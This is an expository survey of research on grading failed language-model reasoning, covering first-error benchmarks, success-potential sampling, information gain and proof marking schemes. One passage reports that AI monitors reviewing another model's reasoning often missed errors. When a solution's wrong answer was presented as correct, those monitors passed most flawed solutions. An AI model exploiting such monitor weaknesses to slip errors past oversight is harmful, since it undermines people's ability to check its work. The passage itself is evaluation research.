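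Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers to avoid biasing them towards one path. Zheng and colleagues ended up supplying them, because their annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. So annotators may need a reference solution to find the first error, even though the method doesn't require one in principle.

A model's score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of how often it locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it recognizes that a correct solution has no errors. A model that reports an error in every solution therefore scores zero. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

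By the end of 2025, large models rarely missed an error in a ProcessBench solution, but they were worse at locating it. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-Max-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Without access to the answers, the three scored 93 to 94 for noticing an error and 79 to 80 for naming the exact step. These scores are calculated differently from the 2024 figures, so the two can't be compared. Wu and colleagues think the benchmark has become too easy because its solutions come from models without extended thinking, which make more elementary mistakes. On their own harder set, the same three models scored 74 to 76 for noticing an error and 64 to 67 for naming the step.

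Researchers in 2026 still use ProcessBench to compare small specialised checkers, which have more room to improve. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 57.4 for its own checker with 7 billion parameters and 73.5 for the best checker of that size. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise found that the strongest checker had a large amount of additional training on step labels. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the same target to models that use tools.

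A checker may score low because its training labels define errors differently from the benchmark. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a checker trained on labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. These labels mark the first step that isn't justified, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. Between the 532nd and the 1,332nd training update, the number of solutions in which the checker raised a flag before the human label rose from 158 to 379. The paper attributes most of the gap to the difference in rules, but did not test this directly. Lean labels can also be wrong. In one example, a step relied on a true fact about divisibility but was labeled an error because its Lean translation named the fact in a form that the software didn't accept.

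### Turning the position into a score

In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab turned the ProcessBench labels into a score from 0 to 10. They kept only the solutions with wrong answers, joined the steps of each into one continuous text, and measured how far into the text the first error falls. For an error at step k, the score is

R = 10 × (length of all steps before k + ½ × length of step k) / total length

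The half places the error in the middle of its step, so no chain can score exactly 0 or 10. If we treat all steps as equally long, chains A and D score 9.2, C scores 8.8 and B scores 0.8.

They then tested how well models can predict this score from the text. Their preferred yardstick is the *concordance correlation coefficient*,

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true scores, and the σs and μs are their standard deviations and means. It is 1 when every prediction is exactly right, and it falls if the predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together. GPT-5 reached 0.69 with a detailed prompt. NeoBERT, a small language model with 250 million parameters that they trained for the task, reached 0.01. It had learned to guess something close to the average every time. On squared error this strategy looks respectable, which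 is why they prefer concordance.

Their own method, called MENTAT, has two stages:

1. The model predicts scores for a set of labelled examples using a very basic prompt. It then studies its worst predictions, looks for patterns in them and rewrites its own instructions. After three rounds, the prompt that did best on a separate set of examples is kept for the next stage.
2. The model uses this prompt to score each new chain three times, and a tiny neural network combines the three predictions into one.

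Using GPT-5, MENTAT reached a concordance of 0.72 with 100 labelled examples and 0.78 with 500. At 500 examples, the rewritten prompt alone gave 0.72, a plain average of three predictions gave 0.75, and the trained network brought it to 0.78. With GPT-4.1, MENTAT did not improve concordance (0.52 with the detailed prompt, and 0.51 and 0.49 with MENTAT). Tchuindjo and Khattab suspect that GPT-4.1 did not reason well enough to analyse its own errors.

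These results concern how predictable the score is, not whether it measures closeness. The task may also be harder than necessary, because the models received the solution without its step boundaries and had to estimate lengths as well as find the mistake. If a judge model only identifies the step containing the mistake, a program can calculate the score exactly.

### Where the score goes wrong

Chain B's near-zero score is as harsh here as it was with the simpler count, since B, like A, needs only one correction. Chain C leaves out the discount but scores almost as well as A. These scores are not useful for separating slips from misunderstandings.

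Padding also changes the score. If chain B opens with six lines restating the problem, its first error moves to step 7 of 12 and its score rises from 0.8 to 5.4. If chain A ends with six lines summarizing its earlier steps, its score falls from 9.2 to 4.6. B now ranks above A, though the reasoning in both is unchanged. Because the formula uses the length of the text, a wordy style has the same effect even without extra steps.

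Even with no padding, the position of the error in a single chain is largely luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if a model has the same chance p of an error at every step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution:

P(first error at step k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p

If p is 0.1, the first error comes at step 10 on average, but the standard deviation is 9.5 steps and the most likely position is step 1. One model could therefore easily write both A and B. We would need about 90 chains to estimate the model's average first-error position with a standard error of one step, and the result would mostly be an estimate of p, which is worth knowing about a model but isn't a property of any one failed attempt.

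In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors on GSM8K and MATH occur within the first four steps. Even if every step were equally likely to go wrong, first errors would be most common early on, because the first error can only come at a later step if all the steps before it were correct. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models find the opening of a problem especially hard.

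### Chains that explore and correct themselves

The prefix labels assume that an error is never corrected later in the chain. Reasoning models often notice a mistake, retract it and continue, so the assumption is doubtful for their chains. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction for clarity, and argue that a simple change of concepts extends it to reasoning with self-correction. Wu and colleagues first have a model summarise each long chain, keeping the steps that contribute to the answer and dropping failed attempts and repeated calculations. Annotators then look for the first error in the summary. This saves them a lot of reading, but the first error in the summary may not be the first in the original chain, because the summariser could drop or repair a mistake that mattered.

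Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, count abandoned attempts instead of removing them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each chain of reasoning as a graph and mark the steps in abandoned branches. The *Failed-Step Fraction* is the share of steps that are marked. They took 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and compared chains only with others for the same question to control for difficulty. In all ten models, chains with a lower fraction were more often right, and the fraction predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the chain or the share of text spent on checking.

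A "failed" step here is one the model abandoned, whether or not it was correct. A chain can therefore reach a wrong answer without any failed steps, as all four of our chains do. The fraction of failed steps predicts success, but it doesn't rank wrong answers by how close they came to a correct derivation.

Feng and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether abandoned branches cause wrong answers. In one, they sampled 64 chains per problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction. On the 2025 AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% compared with picking a chain at random. However, selecting among finished chains does not change their contents, so this test shows only that the fraction is a good predictor.

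The other intervention is better evidence of a cause. It used 80 wrong chains from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. Each chain was cut off after an abandoned branch, and the model continued from there eight times. This was repeated with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
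|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped every time, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias a model after the model has abandoned it. Some of the difference may instead arise because the uncut text leaves the model at a dead end that it still has to get out of. They also found little or no correlation between how early the first failed step came and correctness. An abandoned step isn't necessarily a false one, but this finding is a reason not to infer much from position alone.

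Yeadon and colleagues have more direct evidence that a first error may not matter. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24 of them the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. The errors were of these kinds:

- Eight were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
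- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect what the question asked for.
- Two left the answer without a valid argument.

In one of the two cases in the last group, the model had to say whether a mute makes a resonance frequency of a violin go up or down. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason.

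Zheng and colleagues reported that 52% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained an error, and took this as a sign of the limits of training on final answers alone. Their labels don't show how many of those errors mattered. In the physics questions, 22 of 24 errors were harmless. The models and definitions differ, so that proportion may not carry over, but it is a reason to check how many of the Omni-MATH errors were harmless before drawing the same conclusion.

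Errors in chains that reach the right answer are more likely to be harmless than errors in general, because a serious error would usually have made the answer wrong. Chains that reach a wrong answer can also contain harmless errors. If a chain makes a harmless slip in a side remark at step 2 and the mistake that makes the answer wrong at step 11, the score stops at step 2. Yeadon and colleagues considered labelling the step most responsible for the answer instead, but decided against it because it would require a second, less reliable judgement.

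### Disagreement about the step

Even locating the first error is unreliable. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether there was an error at all. They agreed on the exact step of the error only 43% of the time, and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. The biggest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

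In the main study, physicists labelled about three quarters of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them after debating each one. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one in 51% of cases, against 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models. The typical wrong solution had about 12 steps, so a disagreement of one step moves the score by about 0.8 points out of 10.

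Models that read the finished solutions did worse. Yeadon and colleagues gave the solutions to eight *monitors*, models that read another model's reasoning and report problems, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. On average, a monitor identified the step containing the error in 26% of the flawed solutions. It missed the error in 38%, flagged a later step in 21% and flagged an earlier one in 15%. Counting answers within one step of the error as correct improved the monitors' success rate less than it would have improved that of random guessing, so the wrong answers were not mostly near misses.

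Giving the monitors the correct final answer raised the share of exact hits to 38%, but late flags also rose, to 35%, so a score computed from their reports would often be too high. The monitors also relied heavily on the answer they were given. Yeadon and colleagues took 177 cases in which a monitor had named the exact step without help, and presented the solution's own wrong answer as known to be correct. The monitors then passed 98 of those solutions as free of error, compared with two when they were given the true answer. Benchmarks sometimes contain wrong answers by accident, and 16 of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer.

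An older method finds where a solution departs from a correct one without relying on anyone's judgment. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, had models write their solutions as short Python programs. The program's *state* after each line is the set of values its variables hold. A prefix counts as partially correct if its state is identical to one that a known solution passes through, and the longest such prefix shows how far the attempt got. The longest matching prefix ends at the fifth step in chain A and the third in chain C, while chain B has none. A chain that computes the price of the notebooks before that of the pens matches again once it has both prices.

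Chain D would also get no credit if our original reference were the only known solution. To make this less likely, Ni and colleagues add the model's own successful attempts to the list of known solutions, so D would get credit once the model had solved the problem by D's method. They designed this method for training, where using partially correct solutions as well as fully correct ones raised the share of GSM8K problems solved within 100 attempts by 3 percentage points.

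Ni and colleagues would have preferred a broader definition, in which a prefix is partially correct if some continuation turns it into a correct solution. Read literally, this definition includes every prefix, even chain B, because the continuation could start again and give the whole reference solution. To distinguish chain B from chain A, we have to ask how likely a particular model is to write a continuation that works.

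## How likely was the model to succeed from each point in its chain?

To estimate success potential, an evaluator cuts a chain at some point, gives the model the question and the text before the cut, and lets it continue to a final answer. The evaluator does this many times, with fresh random choices each time, and counts the right answers. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, write the estimate from N continuations of a partial chain c as

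pot(c) ≈ (number of continuations that reach the correct answer) / N

Repeating this with the chain cut at several points shows how the model's chance of success changes along the chain. Nobody has to judge individual steps or compare them with a reference, so chain D isn't penalized for discounting each price first.

On the shop problem, a model that rarely makes subtraction slips would keep a high potential through chain A until the last line. If the same model left out the discount in nine attempts out of ten, its potential would be about 10% before it wrote anything and would stay there through the first three steps of chain C. A late drop from a high potential therefore suggests a slip, while a potential that is low from the start suggests that the model usually gets this problem wrong.

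### From counts to bits

Suppose 4 of 64 continuations reach the right answer. The estimated potential is 4/64 = 1/16, or 4 bits when written as −log₂(1/16). Each additional bit halves the chance of success, and certain success is 0 bits.

The estimate is rough because sampling again from the same point could give a different count (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*). With 4 successes in 64 samples, the 95% interval for the true chance of success runs from about 1.7% to 15%, or from 5.9 bits down to 2.7.

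We learn even less when all 64 continuations fail. If each succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is 5% when p is 4.6%. So p is probably below about 5%, but it could be 3% or one in a million. The distance is probably more than 4.4 bits, with no upper limit. If p were 4%, there would be no successes about 7% of the time and four or more about 25% of the time, so the same partial chain could easily give either result.

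Li and colleagues respond to this by training a checker to predict a range of plausible success rates for each partial chain instead of a single number. They used it to choose among 16 candidate solutions to problems with images, and penalised candidates with many uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a checker trained on the ratios alone.

### How the potential moves along a chain

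Bachmann and colleagues at Apple estimated these curves for six open models, mainly on problems from the AIME. They sampled 128 continuations per cut at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). They also proved that, among chains that end in the right answer, the potential rises on average with every step. This is because the potential before a step equals the average potential after it, over everything the model might write next, and selecting the chains that succeed favours the steps that raised it. By the same argument, the potential falls on average in chains that fail.

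Individual chains are much less orderly. Bachmann and colleagues divided chains into 20 pieces and looked for four patterns. The table gives the share of chains that showed each pattern on the 2024 AIME. It covers only chains with right answers, on questions the model did not always solve.

| Model | Drop of 30 points or more | Rise of 40 points or more in one piece | Below 5% until just before the end | No fall of more than 10 points in one piece |
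|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

The last column probably makes the chains look more erratic than they are. If the true potential were 50% throughout, sampling noise alone would produce a fall of more than 10 points in 5% to 6% of comparisons, or about one per chain. But noise can't plausibly explain the 30-point drops. Bachmann and colleagues say that such drops are more common in reasoning models, but the two Llama models, which aren't reasoning models, had about as many as Qwen3-0.6B and more than Qwen3-32B.

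They call these drops *reasoning tangents*. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly set up an optimisation problem about a box, then tried a standard inequality that gives a bound too loose to settle the question. The step was not necessarily wrong, but most continuations from there did worse. In the original chain, the model went on without using the inequality. It identified the problem's symmetry and then found the root of a cubic equation, and the potential rose after each of these two steps. So a first-error score might not penalise a step that removed much of the model's chance of success.

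The potential can also rise in unexpected places. The last rise in the same chain followed simple arithmetic, although the model had done harder arithmetic reliably just before. Qwen2.5-1.5B's potential rose little when it derived a system of two equations and solved for the first variable, and much more when it substituted that value to get the second. A person would probably have found the substitution easier. The potential shows which steps this model tends to get wrong, and these may not be the ones a teacher would consider hard.

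Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-0.6B improved after receiving as little as 20% of a chain from Qwen3-32B, and solved problems it had not solved before. Chains from gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, also helped, but less. A good beginning is therefore of some use to models other than the one that wrote it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B the beginning of the clean summary that Qwen3-235B writes after its long reasoning. Those results are harder to interpret, because 20% of a polished summary may contain much more of the solution than 20% of the original chain.

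### Where failed chains lose their chance

The table leaves out wrong answers, so evidence on near misses must come from elsewhere. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed chains that Qwen3-4B produced on the 2026 AIME, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the examples they show, the success rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) also report that success tends towards zero as the model receives more of a wrong chain, though not always steadily. They used rare failures on questions that their model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts.

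A model can be likely to fail even before it makes an error. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attempts at competition problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to find where each failed chain went wrong, then sampled several continuations from the last valid segment. In just over 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, every continuation failed despite starting from valid text.

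That percentage depends on the number of continuations sampled. If each continuation has a 5% chance of succeeding, at least one of 8 will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. The fraction of continuations that succeed is therefore more informative than whether any did.

The position of the drop can also help explain a failure. In *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, Merck (2025) examined ten incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to medium-difficulty problems, using data from *Thought Anchors* (2025) that included 100 continuations for every sentence. Merck wanted a method that would be practical to run on larger models, and assumed that the chance of success is p₁ up to some sentence and a lower value, p₂, from then on. His algorithm keeps a probability for each possible position of the drop and samples next from the cut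 expected to reduce the uncertainty most. It found reasonable positions with about 100 continuations for the whole chain, which Merck estimates is roughly a hundredth of the usual number.

The chains failed in quite different ways:

- **Counting digits.** The model had to count how often the digit 4 appears. For the numbers 481 to 488, it wrote that the units digits run from 1 to 8, "so 4 doesn't appear in the units place". The model makes this statement only about a quarter of the time at that point, so it looks like a slip.
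- **Nested multiplication.** The chain was two computations from the answer when the model decided to treat the expression as recursive and wrote an ellipsis. Many continuations from there repeated the recursion until they reached the length limit. The original chain did finish, but it started the recursion from 4 instead of 0 or 12.
- **Converting a number to binary.** The model considered two readings of the question, which gave 19 and 20 bits, and chose the wrong one. Its success rate had no clear drop.

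In the nested multiplication, very little work remained, yet the model was likely to fail, so these two meanings of "close" can differ widely. The binary problem shows a limitation of the algorithm, which assumes exactly one drop and will report a position even if there is no drop. Merck also developed the algorithm using the digit-counting problem, so its success there isn't an independent test.

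*Thought Anchors* notes that some sentences come out almost the same every time they are resampled, so replacing them changes little. To test whether a sentence mattered, the paper compares that sentence with replacements that differ in meaning.

### How much each step adds

A related approach asks how much each step helps to predict the correct answer. In Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, the *information gain* of step j in a single chain is

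gain(j) = log p(Y | chain up to step j) − log p(Y | chain up to step j − 1)

where Y is the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, a step that raises its probability from 1/16 to 1/4 adds 2 bits. Averaged over many problems, this gives the *conditional mutual information* between the step and the answer, which is the amount the step reveals about the answer beyond what was already known. Ton and colleagues get the probabilities from a second model, trained to predict the correct answer directly from a partial chain.

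They designed the method for a case in which counting successful continuations gives misleading results. They asked Llama-3-8B to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for values of x and y below 100,000. It got the first step right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third only 42%. Whether it failed depended mostly on x and y, and it failed particularly often when one was large and the other small. A chain that was going to fail at the addition would therefore usually fail from every earlier cut as well, so its success rate was low from the start. When each method was used to classify individual steps, counting wrongly flagged 86% of the correct ones and information gain only 2%, but information gain missed about half of the wrong steps.

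It did less well on more realistic problems. It flagged 62% of correct steps as wrong on a modified version of GSM8K, and 37% on human-labelled solutions to competition problems. The result also depends on the second model's ability. If that model could solve the shop problem without the chain, it would give 12.20 a high probability from the start, and even a perfect step would raise that probability by almost nothing.

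In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure answer probabilities without training a second model or sampling continuations. They cut a finished chain after each step, add the words "Final Answer:" and run the model once to get its probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They then average the probability of the answer the model eventually chose across the cuts, giving later steps more weight.

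The tests used four benchmarks and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 76% to 92% of the time. Measures based on the model's confidence in its output did so 48% to 59% of the time.

This score is useful for predicting whether an answer is right, but it doesn't measure how close a wrong answer came. For a wrong chain, it measures how firmly the model favoured its wrong answer during the chain. An evaluator who knows the correct option could instead track the probability the model gives it. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) define both quantities and prove that a model can become more certain without becoming more likely to give the right answer. In their tests of sixteen open models, the two quantities were not reliably linked in models with only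 basic training. Further training generally linked them, but the link could weaken on problems too hard for the model, where an evaluator will find many of the failures.

Reading the probabilities also makes the model answer immediately. After reaching 37.80 in chain A, it would have to subtract that from 50 without writing anything down, whereas measuring success potential lets it write out the calculation. Yu and colleagues' method needs a fixed set of answers and access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

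### What the result depends on

*SCAN* (2025) points out that labels produced by sampling measure how well the model continuing the chain can do from a step, not whether the step is correct. Training that model can therefore change the labels. Kim and colleagues trained their model to continue partial wrong chains from which it had succeeded about half the time. Afterwards, misleading beginnings hurt it less, but it also benefited slightly less from correct ones.

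The estimate also depends on how the continuations are generated. At a temperature of zero, a model normally writes the same continuation every time, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Jeon and colleagues compared two ways of prompting a model to continue from the same partial chain. Adding a word such as "Wait" to the model's own text made little difference, but success rates were much higher when a new user message told the model to try another way. Their success rates from later points in the chain may also be lower because the kept text counts towards the length limit, leaving less room to finish.

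Guessing inflates the score. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a potential of 25%, or 2 bits, however bad its reasoning. It scores higher than a model that reasons soundly at first but has a 1-in-16 chance of success on a question that is hard to guess. Bachmann and colleagues had to raise their threshold for a lucky guess from 5% to 25% on a four-option science test. Models also guess on open questions. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B gave the correct answer, 80, without deriving it from anything it had written, and its potential stayed low until the end. Comparing the potential at each point with the success rate from the question alone helps, because a chain that only preserves the chance of a lucky guess shows no gain.

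The potential also often differs from human judgments of which steps are correct, because a model may recover from a false step or make a mistake after a true one. In their work on noisy training labels, Xie and colleagues counted a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation reached the right answer. With seven different models writing the continuations, these labels matched human ones for only 61% to 67% of steps. Disregarding successes in which the model had explicitly corrected the step raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. This mismatch is a serious problem for judging whether a step is true, but it matters less for measuring closeness, since an error that the model usually repairs does little to reduce its chance of success.

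The computation required may be the largest practical obstacle. A continuation from halfway through a chain is about half as long as the chain, so a curve with 20 cuts and 128 continuations per cut requires generating about as much text as 1,280 complete chains. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that generating eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. Hard problems need more continuations because successes are rare, and *GenPRM* (2025) adjusts the number to the estimated difficulty.

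*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to reduce the number of cuts. The evaluator samples from the middle of the chain, looks for the error in the first half if every continuation fails and in the second half otherwise, and repeats. For a 97-step chain with 64 continuations per cut, this takes 7 cuts and 448 continuations, compared with 6,208 continuations if the evaluator samples after every step. But the search assumes that once the chance of success is gone, it doesn't come back. If the model goes off track and later recovers, the search can identify that detour as the error and miss the one that made the answer wrong.

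## How are part marks given to failed proofs?

Estimating success potential requires a correct answer to check against. Many mathematical tasks have none because the question states the result and asks for a proof, so a grader has to read the proof and decide how many marks it deserves. Mathematics competitions usually mark proofs from 0 to 7, and AI researchers have adopted the same scale.

### How a marking scheme works

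A *marking scheme* is a rubric for one problem. It lists results that an attempt might prove and mistakes it might make, with a mark for each. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains how to write one for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO). Under most schemes, an attempt that essentially solves the problem gets 5 to 7 marks, and one that doesn't gets 0 to 2. Marks of 3 and 4 are rare. As a result, a contestant's total is roughly seven times the number of problems solved.

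Suppose the task is to prove that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 3. One proof starts from p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, the two factors are neighbouring even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p, so the product is also a multiple of 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, it is a multiple of 24. A scheme in Chen's style might look like this:

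| What the attempt does | Marks |
|---|---|
| Checks particular primes, or only writes down the factorisation | 0 |
| Proves that p² − 1 is a multiple of 8 | 2 |
| Proves that p² − 1 is a multiple of 3 | 2 |
| Proves everything but doesn't mention that 8 and 3 have no common factor | 6 |
| Gives a complete proof | 7 |

Suppose a model checks the primes 5, 7 and 11, which give 24, 48 and 120. It factorises the expression, shows that the result is a multiple of 8, and concludes that it must be a multiple of 24. It gets 2 marks, both for showing that the result is a multiple of 8. The three checks are correct, but they get no marks because no number of such checks would prove the theorem.

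Two marks out of 7 look low for an attempt that makes no mistake before its last line and needs only one more short argument, about multiples of 3. Chen describes this kind of scheme as "2 + 2 = 7", because either half alone is worth 2 marks but both together are worth 7. The mark depends on the scheme as well as the proof. A more generous scheme might give 1 mark for the factorisation and 3 for each half, and the same attempt would get 4. Chen notes that generosity varies widely between countries, with the United States among the strictest.

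Marking the argument can also rank solutions in the opposite order to outcome accuracy. In Chen's abridged scheme for a USEMO problem that asks for all functions with a certain property, the correct answer alone earns 0, while a complete solution with an incorrect answer loses only 1 mark. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, show a small model giving a correct answer without a proof. The model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It rejected two guesses, wrote down the right pair without deriving it, tested it for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

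Chen also advises against giving marks for merely mentioning a theorem. The contestant should have to apply it and draw a conclusion.

### ProofBench and its grader

The most detailed study of part marks for models' proofs is *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues at Berkeley, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. The resulting dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs.

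Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Its instructions were to reserve at least 4 of the 7 marks for the main ideas and to list trivial observations that should earn nothing. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. They then marked the proofs, treating each scheme as guidance and giving credit for valid alternative methods. For the 41% of proofs that two experts marked, the two marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

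The median mark was 1, so at least half of the proofs got 0 or 1. The scale can't separate those proofs much further.

Ma and colleagues then asked six models to mark the proofs, with different amounts of help. The table shows the average difference between the models' marks and the experts' marks.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
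| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did, and only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. Without either document, all six models gave too many marks on average. On proofs worth 0 to 2 marks, o3 gave 1.7 more marks with neither document than with both, but on proofs worth 5 to 7 it gave 0.8 fewer. In one case, o3 without the documents judged a proof essentially correct and gave it 7 marks. With both documents, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 mark.

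The final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five runs of o3 with both documents. Its average error was 0.93 marks. Ma and colleagues also tested it on proofs by two much weaker models. These proofs averaged 0.85 marks, so giving every proof 0 would have produced an average error of 0.85. ProofGrader's average error was 0.43, while o3 without help was off by 1.76, about twice the error from giving every proof 0.

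The method's agreement with the experts may be slightly inflated, because the experts could look at an AI-generated judgement while they marked and used the same schemes as the graders. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini draft the schemes again, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. With schemes drafted by o3, it was 1.20.

Part marks helped in choosing between attempts. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and each of several graders picked one proof per problem as the best. Human experts gave ProofGrader's picks an average of 4.14 marks. The picks of a grader that could only pass or fail each proof averaged 2.48, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Ma and colleagues give the example of a proof from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a minor arithmetic slip. Experts gave it 6 out of 7, but the pass-or-fail grader failed it.

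### Fatal and recoverable errors

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) covers harder mathematics and doesn't use a 0 to 7 scale. It has 245 problems at the level of university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts also judged 888 proofs written by models, reading each one to the end because the earliest mistake is often a slip that doesn't matter. They labelled an error *recoverable* if a small correction would fix it and *fatal* if it invalidated the whole argument, and recorded the position of the first fatal error.

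This requires the judgement that Yeadon and colleagues avoided, namely which error mattered.

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting gave acceptable proofs for 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. Kong and colleagues sorted its 94 failed proofs, and the 177 from a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, by type of error. Errors of reasoning, such as false claims and logical leaps, fell from 81 in the weaker model to 26 in GPT-5.5. Errors of strategy, such as misreading the problem or pursuing the wrong goal, only fell from 48 to 41. On these problems, a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures were therefore wrong from the outset, so a larger share may have been far from a proof.

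Models were less reliable at judging these proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. It rejected only 55% of the invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts', so many of its correct rejections would not have helped to locate the failure. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like notation or conventional omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones.

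How strictly a model marks depends partly on its instructions. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) found that models marking an undergraduate exam sometimes deducted too much and overlooked valid partial reasoning. Telling them to mark liberally reduced the average error per question for every family of models tested.

### Research proofs

Referees of new research often have less to guide them than competition graders, who know what a full solution looks like. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems with no published solutions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and had two or three experts review each of the 39 resulting proofs.

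The referees chose between four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Some asked how to tell the ratings apart. For a proof with an error or gap, the editors told them to consider whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. If so, the proof needed minor revisions and passed. This test measures how easily a proof can be repaired, and the result depends on the referee's confidence as well as on the proof.

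Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got "six or seven" of the ten problems right. The count is uncertain because some answers were on the edge of what Howlett calls a "somewhat murky threshold". Referees also disagreed about proofs that clearly passed. One considered the best system's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless, and another asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand.

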